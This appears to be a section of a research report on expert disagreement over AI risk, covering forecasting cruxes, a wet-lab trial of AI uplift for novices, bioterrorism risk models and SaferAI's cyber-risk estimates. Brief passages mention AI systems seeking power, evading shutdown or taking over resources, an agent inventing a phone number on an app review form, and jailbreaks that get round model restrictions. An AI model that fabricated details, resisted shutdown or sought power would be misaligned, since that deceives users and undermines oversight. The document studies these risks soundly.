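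The remaining top questions barely overlapped. The concerned group wanted to know whether anyone would find a theoretical solution to the alignment problem and whether major powers would go to war. The sceptics wanted to know about lethal technologies, whether an AI had swung an election on its own initiative, and whether a developer had been forced to disable an expensive AI system because it was seeking power. Rosenberg and colleagues think the questions differed because the groups accept different kinds of evidence. Sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments with many steps and wanted to see dangerous behaviour in the real world. The concerned group thought that past cases were a poor guide to something as new as advanced AI, so they relied more on theory.

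The last row of the table shows the groups' medians 70 points apart on whether the US government would require testing, the widest gap on any of the questions. But the median participant in each group would not change their estimate of the risk after learning the answer. People could therefore argue about that forecast at length without getting any closer to agreeing about the risk.

### The questions closest to misuse

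Few of the questions were about people using AI to do harm. The closest one was about lethal technologies, such as an engineered pathogen that could kill everyone. It concerns the severity of an attack, which is one of the five links between a published model and a catastrophe, but it does not cover whether a person or an AI system would use the weapon.

The sceptics' second most informative question was whether superforecasters would become confident that a technology capable of killing every human being was coming. Many sceptics thought extinction unlikely because killing everyone is so hard, so learning that such a weapon was on its way would remove one of their main reasons for doubt. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction would be 0.75% if superforecasters became confident and 0.19% if they did not. For the median sceptic, though, the question was only 0.45% as informative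 as a question could be.

The median concerned participant would stay at 25% either way, probably because their estimate never depended on a particular weapon. Several concerned participants argued that an AI system far more capable than people would find some way to kill everyone, perhaps only as a side effect of taking over the Earth's resources. Someone who believes that already assumes the means will exist. The group didn't think the answer was obvious, since they gave the event a 40% chance. Distrust of superforecasters doesn't fully explain the result either, since superforecasters' views on AI risk would have moved them somewhat.

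The question about cyberattacks was uninformative for almost everyone. The median VOI was zero for the sceptics and, for the concerned group, too small to register as a percentage of the maximum. The event was again likely enough to matter, since the groups gave it chances of 10% and 20%, but their conditional forecasts were almost the same whether or not it happened. A cyberattack can shut hospitals and cut off a region's electricity, but even a very large one would leave nearly everyone alive.

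The same kind of question could be a good one if it were paired with a different outcome. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that an AI-assisted attack will do $100 billion of damage by 2035. They also think there is a 20% chance of a smaller but still serious cyberattack by 2030. If the smaller attack happened, they would raise their 30% estimate to 60%. If it did not, they would have to lower the estimate to 22.5%. By FRI's formula, this question would be worth about 8% of the maximum, more than three times the value of the concerned group's best 2030 question to that group's median member. So the 2023 results are no reason to stop using cyberattacks to test beliefs about misuse.

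FRI also asked about a possible safeguard, a capable language model that would never describe violence, whatever a user typed, with strong theoretical grounds for believing this. The median concerned participant would put the risk at 8% if someone built one by 2030, and at about 24% otherwise. Several concerned participants explained that their lower estimate came from the theoretical grounds, not from the misuse such a model would prevent, because those grounds would show that researchers had come to understand how language models work. The sceptics would not have changed their estimates.

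In FRI's survey of long-term outcomes, the median concerned participant gave a 12% chance that AI would intentionally cause human extinction by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.02%, a ratio of 600. For extinction that AI caused unintentionally, the figures were 3% and 0.01%. For extinction through human misuse of AI, they were 0.5% and 0.03%, a ratio of about 17.

The groups' estimates were closer still for a misuse catastrophe short of extinction, falling within the same order of magnitude. The sceptics gave a higher probability than the other group did to misuse causing a large fall in human well-being, at 4% against 2%. Most of the gap between 20% and 0.12% was therefore about AI systems acting against people's wishes, so those figures are the wrong measure of how far experts disagree about misuse.

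### Reasons for caution

Someone in the middle of the debate might well find a near-term question more informative than these participants did. With 11 people on each side, a few answers could also change a question's ranking. Rosenberg and colleagues found that many of their cruxes were not reliably better than the others once they allowed for chance. Members of the same group often disagreed about which way an event should shift their views. Some concerned participants would be more worried if METR found dangerous capabilities, while others would be reassured that the testing worked.

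The conditional forecasts were fragile. FRI used a ten-minute and a one-hour version of a question about whether AI would kill large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events. In the ten-minute version, the median concerned participant would sharply raise their estimate of existential risk, to 37%, if this happened. In the one-hour version, the figure was 17%, below the group's initial estimate. Forecasts also varied widely, from 6% to 90%.

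People may not know how they will react to events, either. Concerned participants mostly did not expect new AI policies to change their estimates much, but during the same eight weeks, three of them lowered their estimates because of the attention policymakers were giving AI.

The conditionals are also ambiguous. Someone who says that the risk would be higher if the government passed strict rules on AI might mean that the rules would do harm, or that a government would pass them only if something frightening had already happened. Participants' explanations suggest that most of them meant the second. This is a reasonable way to forecast, but the results therefore cannot show which policies would reduce the risk. To know what a restriction would achieve, a government needs an estimate of its effect with other things held equal.

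The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) also asked about one crux at a time, but people will learn many answers by 2030. If ten answers each closed 5% of the remaining gap, together they would close about 40% of the original gap. That assumes each answer provides independent information. An AI system that can evade shutdown is probably also good at writing software, so discovering one ability would make discovering the other less informative. On the other hand, several alarming events together might persuade a sceptic whom no single event would. FRI lists such combinations among the questions it would like to study.

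The choice of outcome matters most for misuse. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) summary objected that a focus on extinction could mislead, because they thought extinction perhaps five times less likely than other extremely bad outcomes from AI. The groups were somewhat closer when FRI asked about a less extreme outcome, AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, for which the medians were 32% and 1%. But even this threshold is far above those in most work on misuse, and an attack that killed a million people would not meet either definition. Participants also gave only probabilities, so the project could not show whether they differed in how much risk they would accept.

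### Rival authors look for common ground

A smaller exercise in 2025 had a similar result. It brought together writers of two widely read accounts of the future of AI. *AI 2027* describes AI systems that automate AI research and soon far surpass people. *AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, predicts that AI will spread through the economy gradually, as electricity and the internet did. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* had explained that a middle ground between the two is hard to find, partly because people committed to one worldview struggle to understand another.

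In July 2025, Kapoor, Thomas Larsen of *AI 2027* and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini attended a workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They spent two days looking for strongly held disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, could not find any. Carlini then drafted a statement that both sides revised until they could all sign it. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published that November, sets out 11 points of agreement.

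Several of these are conditional. Both sides accept, for example, that AI would not be a normal technology if systems that matched the best humans at virtually everything arrived within a decade, but they disagree about whether that will happen. At the time, the *AI 2027* team's median dates for such systems ranged from 2030 to 2035, whereas Kapoor and Narayanan expected people to keep outperforming the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. As with FRI's groups, their forecasts overlapped for the next few years but not for the longer term, so few early events could show who is right. The overlap is not evidence that the shared forecasts are correct.

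The statement also records agreement on policy, which the 2023 project did not look for. Both sides want AI developers to be open about their safety measures, independent auditors to evaluate their systems, stronger protection for whistleblowers, and governments with enough expertise to follow the industry. They also agree that wide use of AI can help defenders prepare for cyberattacks and other threats that AI makes worse. They did not have to settle their forecasts first because, in terms of the earlier formula, these measures have fairly low costs, so even someone who thinks the added risk is small can support them. The statement does not address whether governments should restrict the release of open-weight models, where the costs are higher and agreement would be harder to reach.

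It is also not quite an adversarial collaboration in Kahneman's sense, because the authors did not set a test and record in advance what each result would mean to them. They did promise to work together on measurements that could show early which of the two futures was approaching.

Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), none of whom wrote *AI 2027*, take up part of that problem in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*. They argue that standard tests can both overstate and understate what AI can do in practice, and they propose giving AI agents a few long, messy real-world tasks and studying the agents' behavior closely. Their work bears on the joint statement, in which both sides accepted that test scores exaggerate practical usefulness but disagreed about how much.

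In Kapoor and colleagues' first trial, an agent had to build a simple iPhone app and get it published in Apple's App Store. It succeeded, but it needed one avoidable human intervention after forgetting where some login details were stored, and it made up a phone number for Apple's review form. The trial cost about $1,000, of which only $25 went on developing the app. They warn that app stores should prepare for a flood of automated spam, so tests like this can give early notice of some kinds of misuse. But one success shows only that an agent can do something under favourable conditions. To settle an argument about how reliable agents are, researchers would have to repeat the task many times and report how often the agent failed.

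## Did evidence on AI and biology settle the factual dispute?

Most of the cruxes in the 2023 project will not be resolved before 2030, but two questions about AI and biology that bear more directly on misuse already have been. FRI asked experts how much the risk of an epidemic would rise if AI could match leading virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, and AI matched them within months. Active Site, a research non-profit, then tested whether AI helped beginners in a real laboratory, and found that AI helped much less than most forecasters had predicted.

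*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reviewed the kind of evidence sceptics had been asking for. It covered research on how AI might increase biological risk, through chatbots that give information and help with planning, and through specialised tools for designing biological material. Most of the research was new, much of it was speculative, and its methods were often weak. The paper argued that researchers need a sound account of how AI would lead to harm, and a reliable way to test that account, to find out whether AI increases the risk.

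### The virology test

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, conducted in the winter of 2024–25. Of the experts, 59% knew both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and the rest knew one of them. Participants estimated the probability that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028, then estimated it again under 13 assumptions about what AI could do by early 2026.

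The median expert gave 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. The test measures whether someone can work out what went wrong in an experiment and how to fix it, which takes practical knowledge that specialists usually pick up in the lab. Some other capabilities raised the median by a similar amount, and the superforecasters' answers were much like the experts'.

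In theory, this was an excellent crux. Suppose an expert with those two estimates gave AI a 10% chance of passing the test in time, which implies a risk of about 0.17% if it did not pass. By FRI's 2023 formula, the question would be worth about 7.5% of the maximum, compared with 2.4% for the concerned group's best 2030 question. The two estimates are consistent only if the expert thinks a pass is at most 20% likely, so a pass would also be a surprise.

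*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the median respondent expected AI to reach this level only after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by April 2025, about two months after the survey ended. METR (2026) reports that o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on questions from their own specialities.

FRI also asked about a scenario closer to what an attacker would need, in which AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus. The median expert put the risk at 1.25%, falling to 0.4% if AI companies kept the weights of their best models private and blocked jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's restrictions), and sellers of synthetic DNA checked their customers and orders. Together, the median expert expected these safeguards to remove about 90% of the added risk. Private weights are harder to count on now than in 2025, since open models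 trail the best closed ones by only months, at least in cybersecurity.

### Did estimates of the risk rise?

If the experts had followed their own conditional forecasts, the news about o3 should have raised the median from 0.3% to 1.5%. The closest check is a later FRI survey of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the survey's median for 2028 was again 0.3%. At most a quarter of respondents gave an estimate above 1%.

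The later survey also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage without killing 100,000 people. This broader definition should have raised the estimates, so it cannot explain why the median was no higher than before. The change in respondents might explain it. Superforecasters made up 39% of the later sample, compared with 32% of the earlier one, and the individual experts were probably mostly different. Some respondents may not have known that AI had passed the test.

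Another possibility is that the experts had answered a slightly different question. Those who expected AI to pass after 2030 had to imagine it passing by early 2026, which meant imagining that AI had improved much faster than they expected. They may have pictured many other dangerous abilities arriving at the same time. When o3 passed, people could see what else it could and could not do.

The two surveys gave similar estimates on a different question. The earlier experts put the risk at 1.25% if half of non-experts could make influenza virus, and the later respondents put it at 1.3% if half of beginners could complete a set of laboratory tasks. Those tasks are easier than making influenza virus, so the match may be partly luck. Still, it suggests that the two groups had similar views of how dangerous widespread laboratory skill would be. They may have differed mainly over whether a high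 score on a written test meant that beginners would acquire that skill.

It is reasonable to doubt that passing a benchmark shows greater danger, and this is a weakness of using benchmarks as cruxes. An expert may choose a test because it seems to stand for something that matters, such as the ability to teach a beginner. When AI passes, the expert can honestly conclude either that the danger has grown or that the test was a poor stand-in. Researchers had to study beginners to find out which conclusion was right.

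### Eight weeks in a laboratory

In the summer of 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience spent four hours a day, five days a week, in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading AI models, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests. Participants knew their goals but got no instructions for reaching them, and could try as often as they liked. The scientists who assessed their samples did not know which group had produced them.

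Three of the five tasks, called "core" tasks, together resemble the stages of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The materials were low-risk. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for each task.

| Task | Internet and AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small amounts of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
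| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring genetic material | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The last row shows the main outcome, which Hong and colleagues had registered in advance. Only four people with AI and five without it finished, so two more successes in the AI group would have put that group ahead. The researchers had designed the trial to detect a rise from 18.8% to 40.4%. Because so few people in either group finished, the trial had little power to detect a smaller effect, as the earlier calculation about a doubling of the odds showed.

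The trial was much better at ruling out a large effect. The median forecaster had expected 27% of the AI group to finish. If that had been the true rate for people like these, there would have been about a one-in-a-million chance that four or fewer of the 77 finished. The result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 13%, twice the rate in the internet group. The trial refuted the median forecast, but AI could still double a beginner's chances or do nothing for them.

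Other results suggest that AI may give a modest benefit. Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI would make success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely. The 95% range was 0.74 to 2.62, and the model gave an 85.5% probability that the effect was positive. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than a planned one.

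They also divided the four main tasks into 22 steps. At 21 of those steps, the completion rate was higher in the AI group than in the internet group. These results are not independent, because the same people attempted the steps in sequence, and a group that starts well will also tend to be ahead at later steps. The clearest benefit was in growing cells. Among people who attended nearly every session, 80% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 63% of the internet group, a statistically significant difference. In the full sample, the difference fell just short of significance.

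The trial left out some of what a real attacker would have to do. Active Site supplied the laboratory and the materials, and participants did not have to join the tasks into one project. But they had only eight weeks and could not study at home. Half of them were studying a biological science, so they knew something about the subject even though they were beginners at laboratory work.

### Why a good test score did not help beginners more

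Performance on individual tasks doesn't fit very well with the common explanation for such results. That explanation is that AI supplies knowledge, while laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the know-how that people gain only by doing something. Keeping cells alive takes sterile technique and the ability to judge whether they look healthy, which people normally learn from a mentor. Yet more than half of the internet group succeeded, and the AI group did better still, succeeding about six days sooner. The AI group did slightly worse at assembling DNA, even though that depends more on knowing which pieces and materials to choose.

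The chat records suggest why. The models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials for assembling DNA. People with AI first requested materials sooner than the others but were about equally likely to request the right ones. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans published a reanalysis of the records, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, for SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the research institute RAND. They found that the models had frequently given incorrect advice, and that models from 2026 give more accurate advice, recommending the right DNA pieces and method where a 2025 model had recommended the wrong ones.

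If bad advice was a large part of the problem, the trial becomes less reassuring as models improve. But better advice on DNA could not have raised the main result above 18%. Only 18% of the AI group produced the virus, so no more than that could have completed all three core tasks, even if everyone had assembled the DNA perfectly.

Beginners may also have been unable to use the information the models could provide. Specialists wrote the questions on the virology test, using the right terms and including the relevant details. A beginner may not know what to ask or may not recognise a wrong answer. In the trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model, although everyone had four hours of training in using AI. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource.

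As the weeks passed, the people with access to AI came to think that it was helping them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Someone who judges uplift by imagining what a beginner could do with a chatbot may be making the same mistake as the people without access.

These explanations lead to different predictions. If the main obstacle was hands-on skill, beginners with 2026 models should do about as badly as before. If it was wrong advice from the models, beginners should now do clearly better at assembling DNA. If beginners didn't know how to use the models, training or a better interface should help even with the old models. Researchers could test all three by repeating the trial, which makes this a better question for sceptics and worriers to argue about than whether AI is dangerous in general.

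### Who predicted the trial best?

The 77 people in FRI's later survey forecast the results before anyone knew them. The median forecaster expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. Virologists were furthest off, with medians of 30% and 40%. Superforecasters were closest, at 8% and 16%, and biosecurity experts were in between.

Virologists did worst, which is odd because specialists often stress how hard laboratory work is. They may have forgotten what it is like to be a beginner. Active Site made a similar mistake when it planned the trial, after consulting experts and running a pilot.

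Parry and colleagues call the order of the three groups robust, but that is too strong. When they repeatedly resampled the forecasts, the order stayed the same in more than 75% of samples, so it could have changed in up to a quarter. None of the four differences they tested was significant at the usual 5% level. The closest was the virologists' forecast for the AI group, with a p-value of 0.065. The 15 most accurate people across 12 questions were ten superforecasters, five biosecurity experts and no virologists, but the study had only 17 virologists.

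The ranking also depends on what counts as accuracy. The superforecasters' medians imply that AI would double a beginner's chance of success, while the virologists' imply an increase of only a third. Hong and colleagues' best estimate for the core tasks was an increase of 32%. The virologists were badly wrong about how many beginners would succeed, but their medians were closer on uplift. The trial's estimate is uncertain, and a ratio of two medians may not match what any individual expected. Even so, the result is a poor reason to ignore specialists on uplift, the question that matters most for AI policy.

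### A small change in the estimated risk

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the forecasters answered again after seeing the trial's results and each other's predictions. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

Far more people lowered their estimate of the risk than raised it, so the fall is unlikely to be noise. It is less clear that the trial caused it. People who had overestimated the success rates should have learned more from the results than people who had predicted them well. Yet six of the 15 most accurate forecasters and 20 of the other 50 lowered their estimates, which is 40% of each group. Parry and colleagues do not give the size of each person's change, and 15 is a small group. But if surprise at the results had been the main cause, the less accurate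 forecasters should have been clearly more likely to lower their estimates.

Estimates of the risk also became much less spread out, as people hope will happen when a crux is resolved. This did not happen in the 2022 tournament. Parry and colleagues credit both the laboratory results and seeing other people's forecasts. Forecasters who converged because of the results learned something about the world, but those who moved towards the middle because they saw that they were outliers may have learned only what other forecasters believed. The survey cannot separate these effects, though FRI could have done so by showing half of the forecasters the results without the other predictions.

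The forecasters had good reasons not to change their forecasts much. The trial used models from mid-2025, while the forecasts were for 2028, and its result was uncertain. But the forecasters' answers to hypothetical questions suggest that, more fundamentally, they did not think beginners' success determines most of the risk.

### Five times the skill, twice the risk

FRI asked the forecasters to imagine that Active Site repeated the trial in 2026 with newer models. Their median estimate of the risk was 0.7% if 25% of the AI group and 5% of the internet group completed the core tasks (a fivefold uplift), compared with 0.3% if nothing had changed. It was 1.3% if half of the participants succeeded.

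A simple model reproduces these answers. Suppose 0.1 percentage points of the 0.3% come from people whose success rises in proportion to that of the beginners in the trial, and the other 0.2 points do not depend on beginners. Multiplying the first part by five gives a total of 0.7%, the forecasters' median, and multiplying it by ten gives 1.2%, close to their 1.3%. The forecasters probably did not reason this way, and medians can hide very different individual views. But their answers are what we would expect if they thought that about a third of the danger depends on beginners.

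In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Luca Righetti, who later became one of the trial's senior authors, estimates the danger from lone attackers in a way that shows where the rest might come from. The model covers three kinds of people: those with doctorates in laboratory biology, those with a first degree in a science or technical subject, and others. For each kind it multiplies six quantities:

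1. the number of such people
2. the share who could make a virus in a laboratory
3. their chance of managing the other practical steps without being stopped
4. the share who would try in a given year
5. the chance that an attack would start an epidemic
6. the number of deaths if it did.

The first five together give a yearly risk of about 0.15%. In Righetti's central figures, around three-quarters of that comes from people with doctorates in laboratory biology. There are few of them, but each is much more likely to be able to make a virus, and Righetti assumes they are also more likely to try. If AI made everyone else five times as likely to succeed in the laboratory, and nothing else changed, the total risk would roughly double. FRI's forecasters reached nearly the same answer using their own judgement.

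Righetti's main scenario is more alarming because it changes several things at once. AI enables an extra 10% of science graduates to make influenza virus, helps the biologists too, and helps people plan the rest of an attack. The yearly risk rises to about 1%. But Righetti also assumes that people without doctorates would become about twice as likely to try once they knew AI could help them. Without that assumption, the risk would be about 40% lower. Laboratory trials can't test the assumption because their participants don't intend to kill anyone. It concerns intent, the first of the five links between a model and a catastrophe, and evidence on it would have to come from studying real terrorists.

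The 11 specialists and superforecasters who reviewed the model also estimated each quantity. Some people's ranges for the same quantity, from the 5th to the 95th percentile, did not overlap. They were more uncertain about quantities further removed from laboratory work. The typical range covered a factor of about ten for the number of people able to make a virus, a hundred for the yearly chance of an epidemic, and a thousand for expected deaths. Active Site's trial gives evidence on the part of the chain they were least uncertain about.

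### The disagreement about the starting point

The forecasters in FRI's later survey disagreed widely about the risk even before they considered better AI models. A quarter of them put it at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more, which is at least 200 times as high. None of the questions about AI produced a change nearly that large.

This matters for policy because the risk a model adds depends on the starting risk as well as on uplift. Suppose one person puts the yearly risk at 0.005% and thinks a new model would multiply it by ten. The model would add 0.045 percentage points, just under the 0.05 that Ana, the stricter of the two people in the earlier example, would accept. A second person puts the yearly risk at 1% and thinks the model would raise it by only a tenth. That adds 0.1 points, twice Ana's limit. If both share Ana's limit, the first would release the model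 and the second would restrict it, although the first expects far more uplift. A perfect trial of uplift would not resolve their disagreement, because it would not measure the starting risk.

Nobody is known to have deliberately caused a modern epidemic on this scale, so there is little historical evidence for the starting point. The disagreement is factual, but neither the virology test nor the trial addressed it.

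The estimates also cover different risks. FRI's surveys asked about "human-caused" outbreaks, and Parry and colleagues specify that this includes accidental releases from laboratories, so the surveys' median does not measure misuse alone. Righetti's model, which covers only deliberate attacks by individuals or very small groups, gives 0.15%, and its reviewers' median was 0.1%. If these figures and FRI's 0.3% are all roughly right, individuals and very small groups account for between a third and a half of the total risk, and accidents, states and larger groups account for the rest.

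AI could affect the risks of deliberate attacks and laboratory leaks in opposite ways. Better troubleshooting might make a careful laboratory safer while making an attacker more capable. Two people could both put the total risk at 0.3%, one because they fear terrorists and the other because they fear leaks, and they should react quite differently to a trial of AI with beginners. Future surveys could easily distinguish these views by asking for separate estimates of the two risks.

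### Evidence from 2026

The argument over tacit knowledge has continued. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (October 2026), Jia, Bostock and Mak argue that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, so security experts should not count on inexperience to stop people. They and their co-authors draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory work. Active Site's results partly support both sides. About 94% of the beginners failed to complete the core tasks in eight weeks, so inexperience was a serious obstacle. But nine succeeded without a teacher, five of them without AI, and a barrier that stops most people can still be a weak defence if enough of them try.

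Beginners gain much more from AI on written tasks than in the laboratory. Early in 2026, novices with access to AI were about four times as accurate on written biology tasks related to security as novices with only the internet. The novices with AI beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert score, but did worse than the AI models alone, which is consistent with the idea that people don't get all they could out of a model. A ten-person pilot of laboratory work at Los Alamos National Laboratory also found a small benefit from AI, but the study was too small to be conclusive.

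New evidence also covers trained biologists, who account for most of the starting risk in Righetti's model. In a study reported in 2026, Anthropic tested 33 people with doctoral-level training on plans for a catastrophic biological scenario. Those with AI scored 0.64 out of 1 on average, and those without it scored 0.37. Even the best plans were not fully workable, and the study did not test whether people could carry them out in a laboratory. But if AI helps specialists more than beginners, then Active Site, which studied beginners, tested the group in which AI has the smallest effect on risk.

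These findings make the 2025 trial less reassuring about current models, but they do not show that current models would have produced a different result. Rodriguez and colleagues' work is the most relevant because they identified a specific fault that contributed to the beginners' failure and that newer models have partly overcome. Only another trial would show how much this improvement matters in the lab.

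The median forecast among FRI's forecasters was that 7% of beginners with AI would complete the core tasks if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% if it did so in 2030. Half of them gave between 6% and 7.5% for 2026, a narrow range for a group that had just overestimated the first result by a factor of five. They made these forecasts before the reanalysis showed how much the advice had improved. FRI's earlier experts had underestimated AI, expecting it to need at least five more years to pass a test that it passed within months.

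## How are disputes about AI-assisted cyberattacks broken into estimates?

The laboratory trial tested how well beginners do with AI, but the forecasters disagreed far more about how likely an epidemic was in the first place. For cyberattacks, the research organisation SaferAI has tried to put a number on every factor between an AI model and the damage, including those that nobody can test directly. Anyone who doubts the total can then look for the specific estimate they disagree with.

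### The IDEA protocol

SaferAI collects its estimates with the IDEA protocol, a variant of the Delphi method of questioning experts in rounds. It has four steps:

1. Investigate: each expert studies the same material and makes a first estimate alone, with reasons.
2. Discuss: the experts see each other's estimates and reasons, and a facilitator leads a discussion of the differences.
3. Estimate: each expert makes a second, final estimate.
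4. Aggregate: the researchers combine the final estimates mathematically, for example by averaging them.

Under the protocol, experts estimate each quantity by giving the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies between the two limits. The fourth answer is necessary because people mean different things by "plausible". For example, two experts might both give an attack a 10% to 40% chance of success, with a best guess of 20%, but one is 90% confident in that range and the other only 60%. To compare them, an analyst can widen the second expert's range around the best guess by a factor of 90/60, which makes it 5% to 50%.

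The discussion is meant to share evidence, test people's reasoning and check that everyone is answering the same question. Experts don't have to agree, because if they did, they might defer to whoever was most senior or most stubborn, and the researchers would no longer know what each of them believed. Averaging can also hide disagreement. If half the experts say 10% and half say 50%, the average is 30%, which none of them believes, so researchers should publish the individual estimates as well.

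### A pilot on one step of an attack

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour online workshop that tried the protocol. In the workshop's scenario, criminals break into a large American company to steal from it or demand a ransom. The scenario has six parts: how many groups would try this, how often each would try, their chance of getting in, their chance of then creating and installing working malware, their chance of then achieving their aims, and the damage if they do. The workshop covered only the malware step, because it depends on programming skill, which benchmarks already test.

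Professional forecasters had estimated a 25% chance of success at this step without AI. The experts estimated how much AI would raise that chance, assuming the criminals could get a model to cooperate. To describe the model's capability, the researchers used Cybench, a benchmark of 40 security puzzles, each listed with the time the fastest human team took to solve it. They chose five puzzles, with times from seven minutes to five and a half hours. For each, the experts assumed it was the hardest puzzle the criminals' model could solve. They had seven and a half minutes to make an estimate, five to discuss it and two and a half to revise it.

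The experts put the chance of success at 30–35% with the models of early 2025, a small uplift over the baseline, and at 40–65% with a model that could solve the whole benchmark. The top of the higher range would be 2.6 times the baseline.

Very few people produced these figures. Nine experts attended, and seven answered every question. The researchers then excluded two of the seven, who had read the question differently from the others, so some of the apparent disagreement about AI was about what the question meant. The remaining experts also made different assumptions, such as whether the model could solve a puzzle every time or only once. Several asked how strong the company's defences were, which the scenario did not specify.

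Clearer wording would not have removed all of the disagreement. The experts worked in two groups. On the second-hardest puzzle, the three remaining people in one group gave final estimates of 55% to 60%, while the two in the other both gave 33%. The first group reasoned that many criminals have limited technical skill, so a model that could solve such puzzles would help them a lot. The second group thought that real malware involves many connected problems that a self-contained puzzle leaves out, and that few criminals know how to use a model well. When AI passed the virology test, biology experts faced the same central question of how much they could infer from a test score about what people can do with a model. Murray and colleagues concluded that more puzzles would not settle this question, and recommended studies that measure uplift directly.

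Discussion seems to have widened the gap between the groups. Their average estimates for that puzzle differed by 18 percentage points before they talked and by 25 afterwards, mostly because one member of the first group went from 40% to 55%. Five people are too few to prove much, but experts can evidently drift towards their own group's view even when nobody asks them to agree, and with only one group that drift would have looked like a gain in accuracy.

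### Multiplying the factors

In December 2025 SaferAI published a fuller method and nine models that use it. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, explain the method. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, apply it to scenarios that range from amateur phishing to espionage by states. Each model estimates a yearly loss by multiplying four factors:

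attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success.

An invented example shows how quickly small differences grow.

| Factor | First expert | Second expert |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 200 |
| Attempts per group per year | 10 | 20 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 4% | 8% |
| Damage per success | $1 million | $2 million |
| Expected yearly loss | $40 million | $640 million |

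The experts differ only twofold on each of the four factors, but their totals differ sixteenfold (2⁴). If they compared only the totals, each might think the other was being unreasonable. Settling any one factor would reduce the gap to eightfold.

Now suppose that the experts have the same sixteenfold gap, but differ eightfold on the number of groups and by only 26% on each of the other factors. Agreeing on the number of groups would reduce the gap to a factor of two. Agreeing on the chance of success would still leave them almost 13 times apart, so a better test of what AI can do would barely help. Finding the largest difference before funding research is therefore useful, although the factor that divides people most may also be the hardest to study.

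SaferAI carries each expert's uncertainty through to the total with Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs. Each time, the computer picks an expert, draws a value for each factor from that person's range, and multiplies the values. Drawing every value from the same expert preserves the connections between that person's answers. For example, someone who expects many attackers may also expect each of them to do more damage.

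The simulation also corrects the mistake of simply multiplying best guesses. Suppose each of the four factors is equally likely to be half or double its best guess, independently of the others. The product of the best guesses is the middle result, but the average is 1.25⁴, or about 2.4, times as high, because a few very large losses pull it up. Two experts with identical best guesses can therefore expect different losses if one is less certain.

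The models measure harm only in dollars. That makes scenarios easy to compare, but it leaves out deaths, such as those from an attack on a hospital. Most of the scenarios are ordinary crime or espionage, not catastrophic misuse.

### Where the experts diverged

Human experts estimated AI's effect in only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. Murray and colleagues approached 43 people, and nine took part. The model had ten factors because it split the chance of success into several steps. With five levels of AI ability, that meant up to 50 sets of estimates per person. Superforecasters led the discussion between the two rounds.

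The experts disagreed most about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage, and these disagreements grew as the imagined AI became more capable. Their estimates of the chance of success at each step did not diverge in this way, partly because a 25% chance can rise at most fourfold, while the number of attackers has no such limit. This pattern is awkward for researchers because benchmarks test the skills that determine whether an attack succeeds, rather than the quantities the experts disagreed about most.

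The experts' stated confidence varied in how reliable it was. Experts whose estimates are far from the others' should usually give wider ranges, unless they know something the others don't. Among the nine experts, the correlation between a person's distance from the group average and the width of their range varied from 0.08, or almost none, to 0.8. One expert's estimate for a factor with AI was a third of its level without AI, apparently because they had overlooked that baseline.

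Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers. They published the numbers partly so that experts could say which ones they dispute. Numbers are also easier to refute than vague claims. If a model predicts that AI will multiply damage by ten, but losses then barely change, something in the model is wrong.

### Simulated experts

A human panel takes weeks or months, so for the other eight scenarios SaferAI asked a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to play five security specialists with different backgrounds. A human expert then checked the answers for implausible values.

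Panels of human and simulated experts both estimated the ransomware scenario. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. If their estimates of attackers, attempts and damage had all been 70% lower, the product would have been less than 3% of the human figure (0.3³), even with perfect agreement about the chance of success. The human experts' actual estimates of how much AI multiplied the total risk were in some cases more than ten times the simulated experts'.

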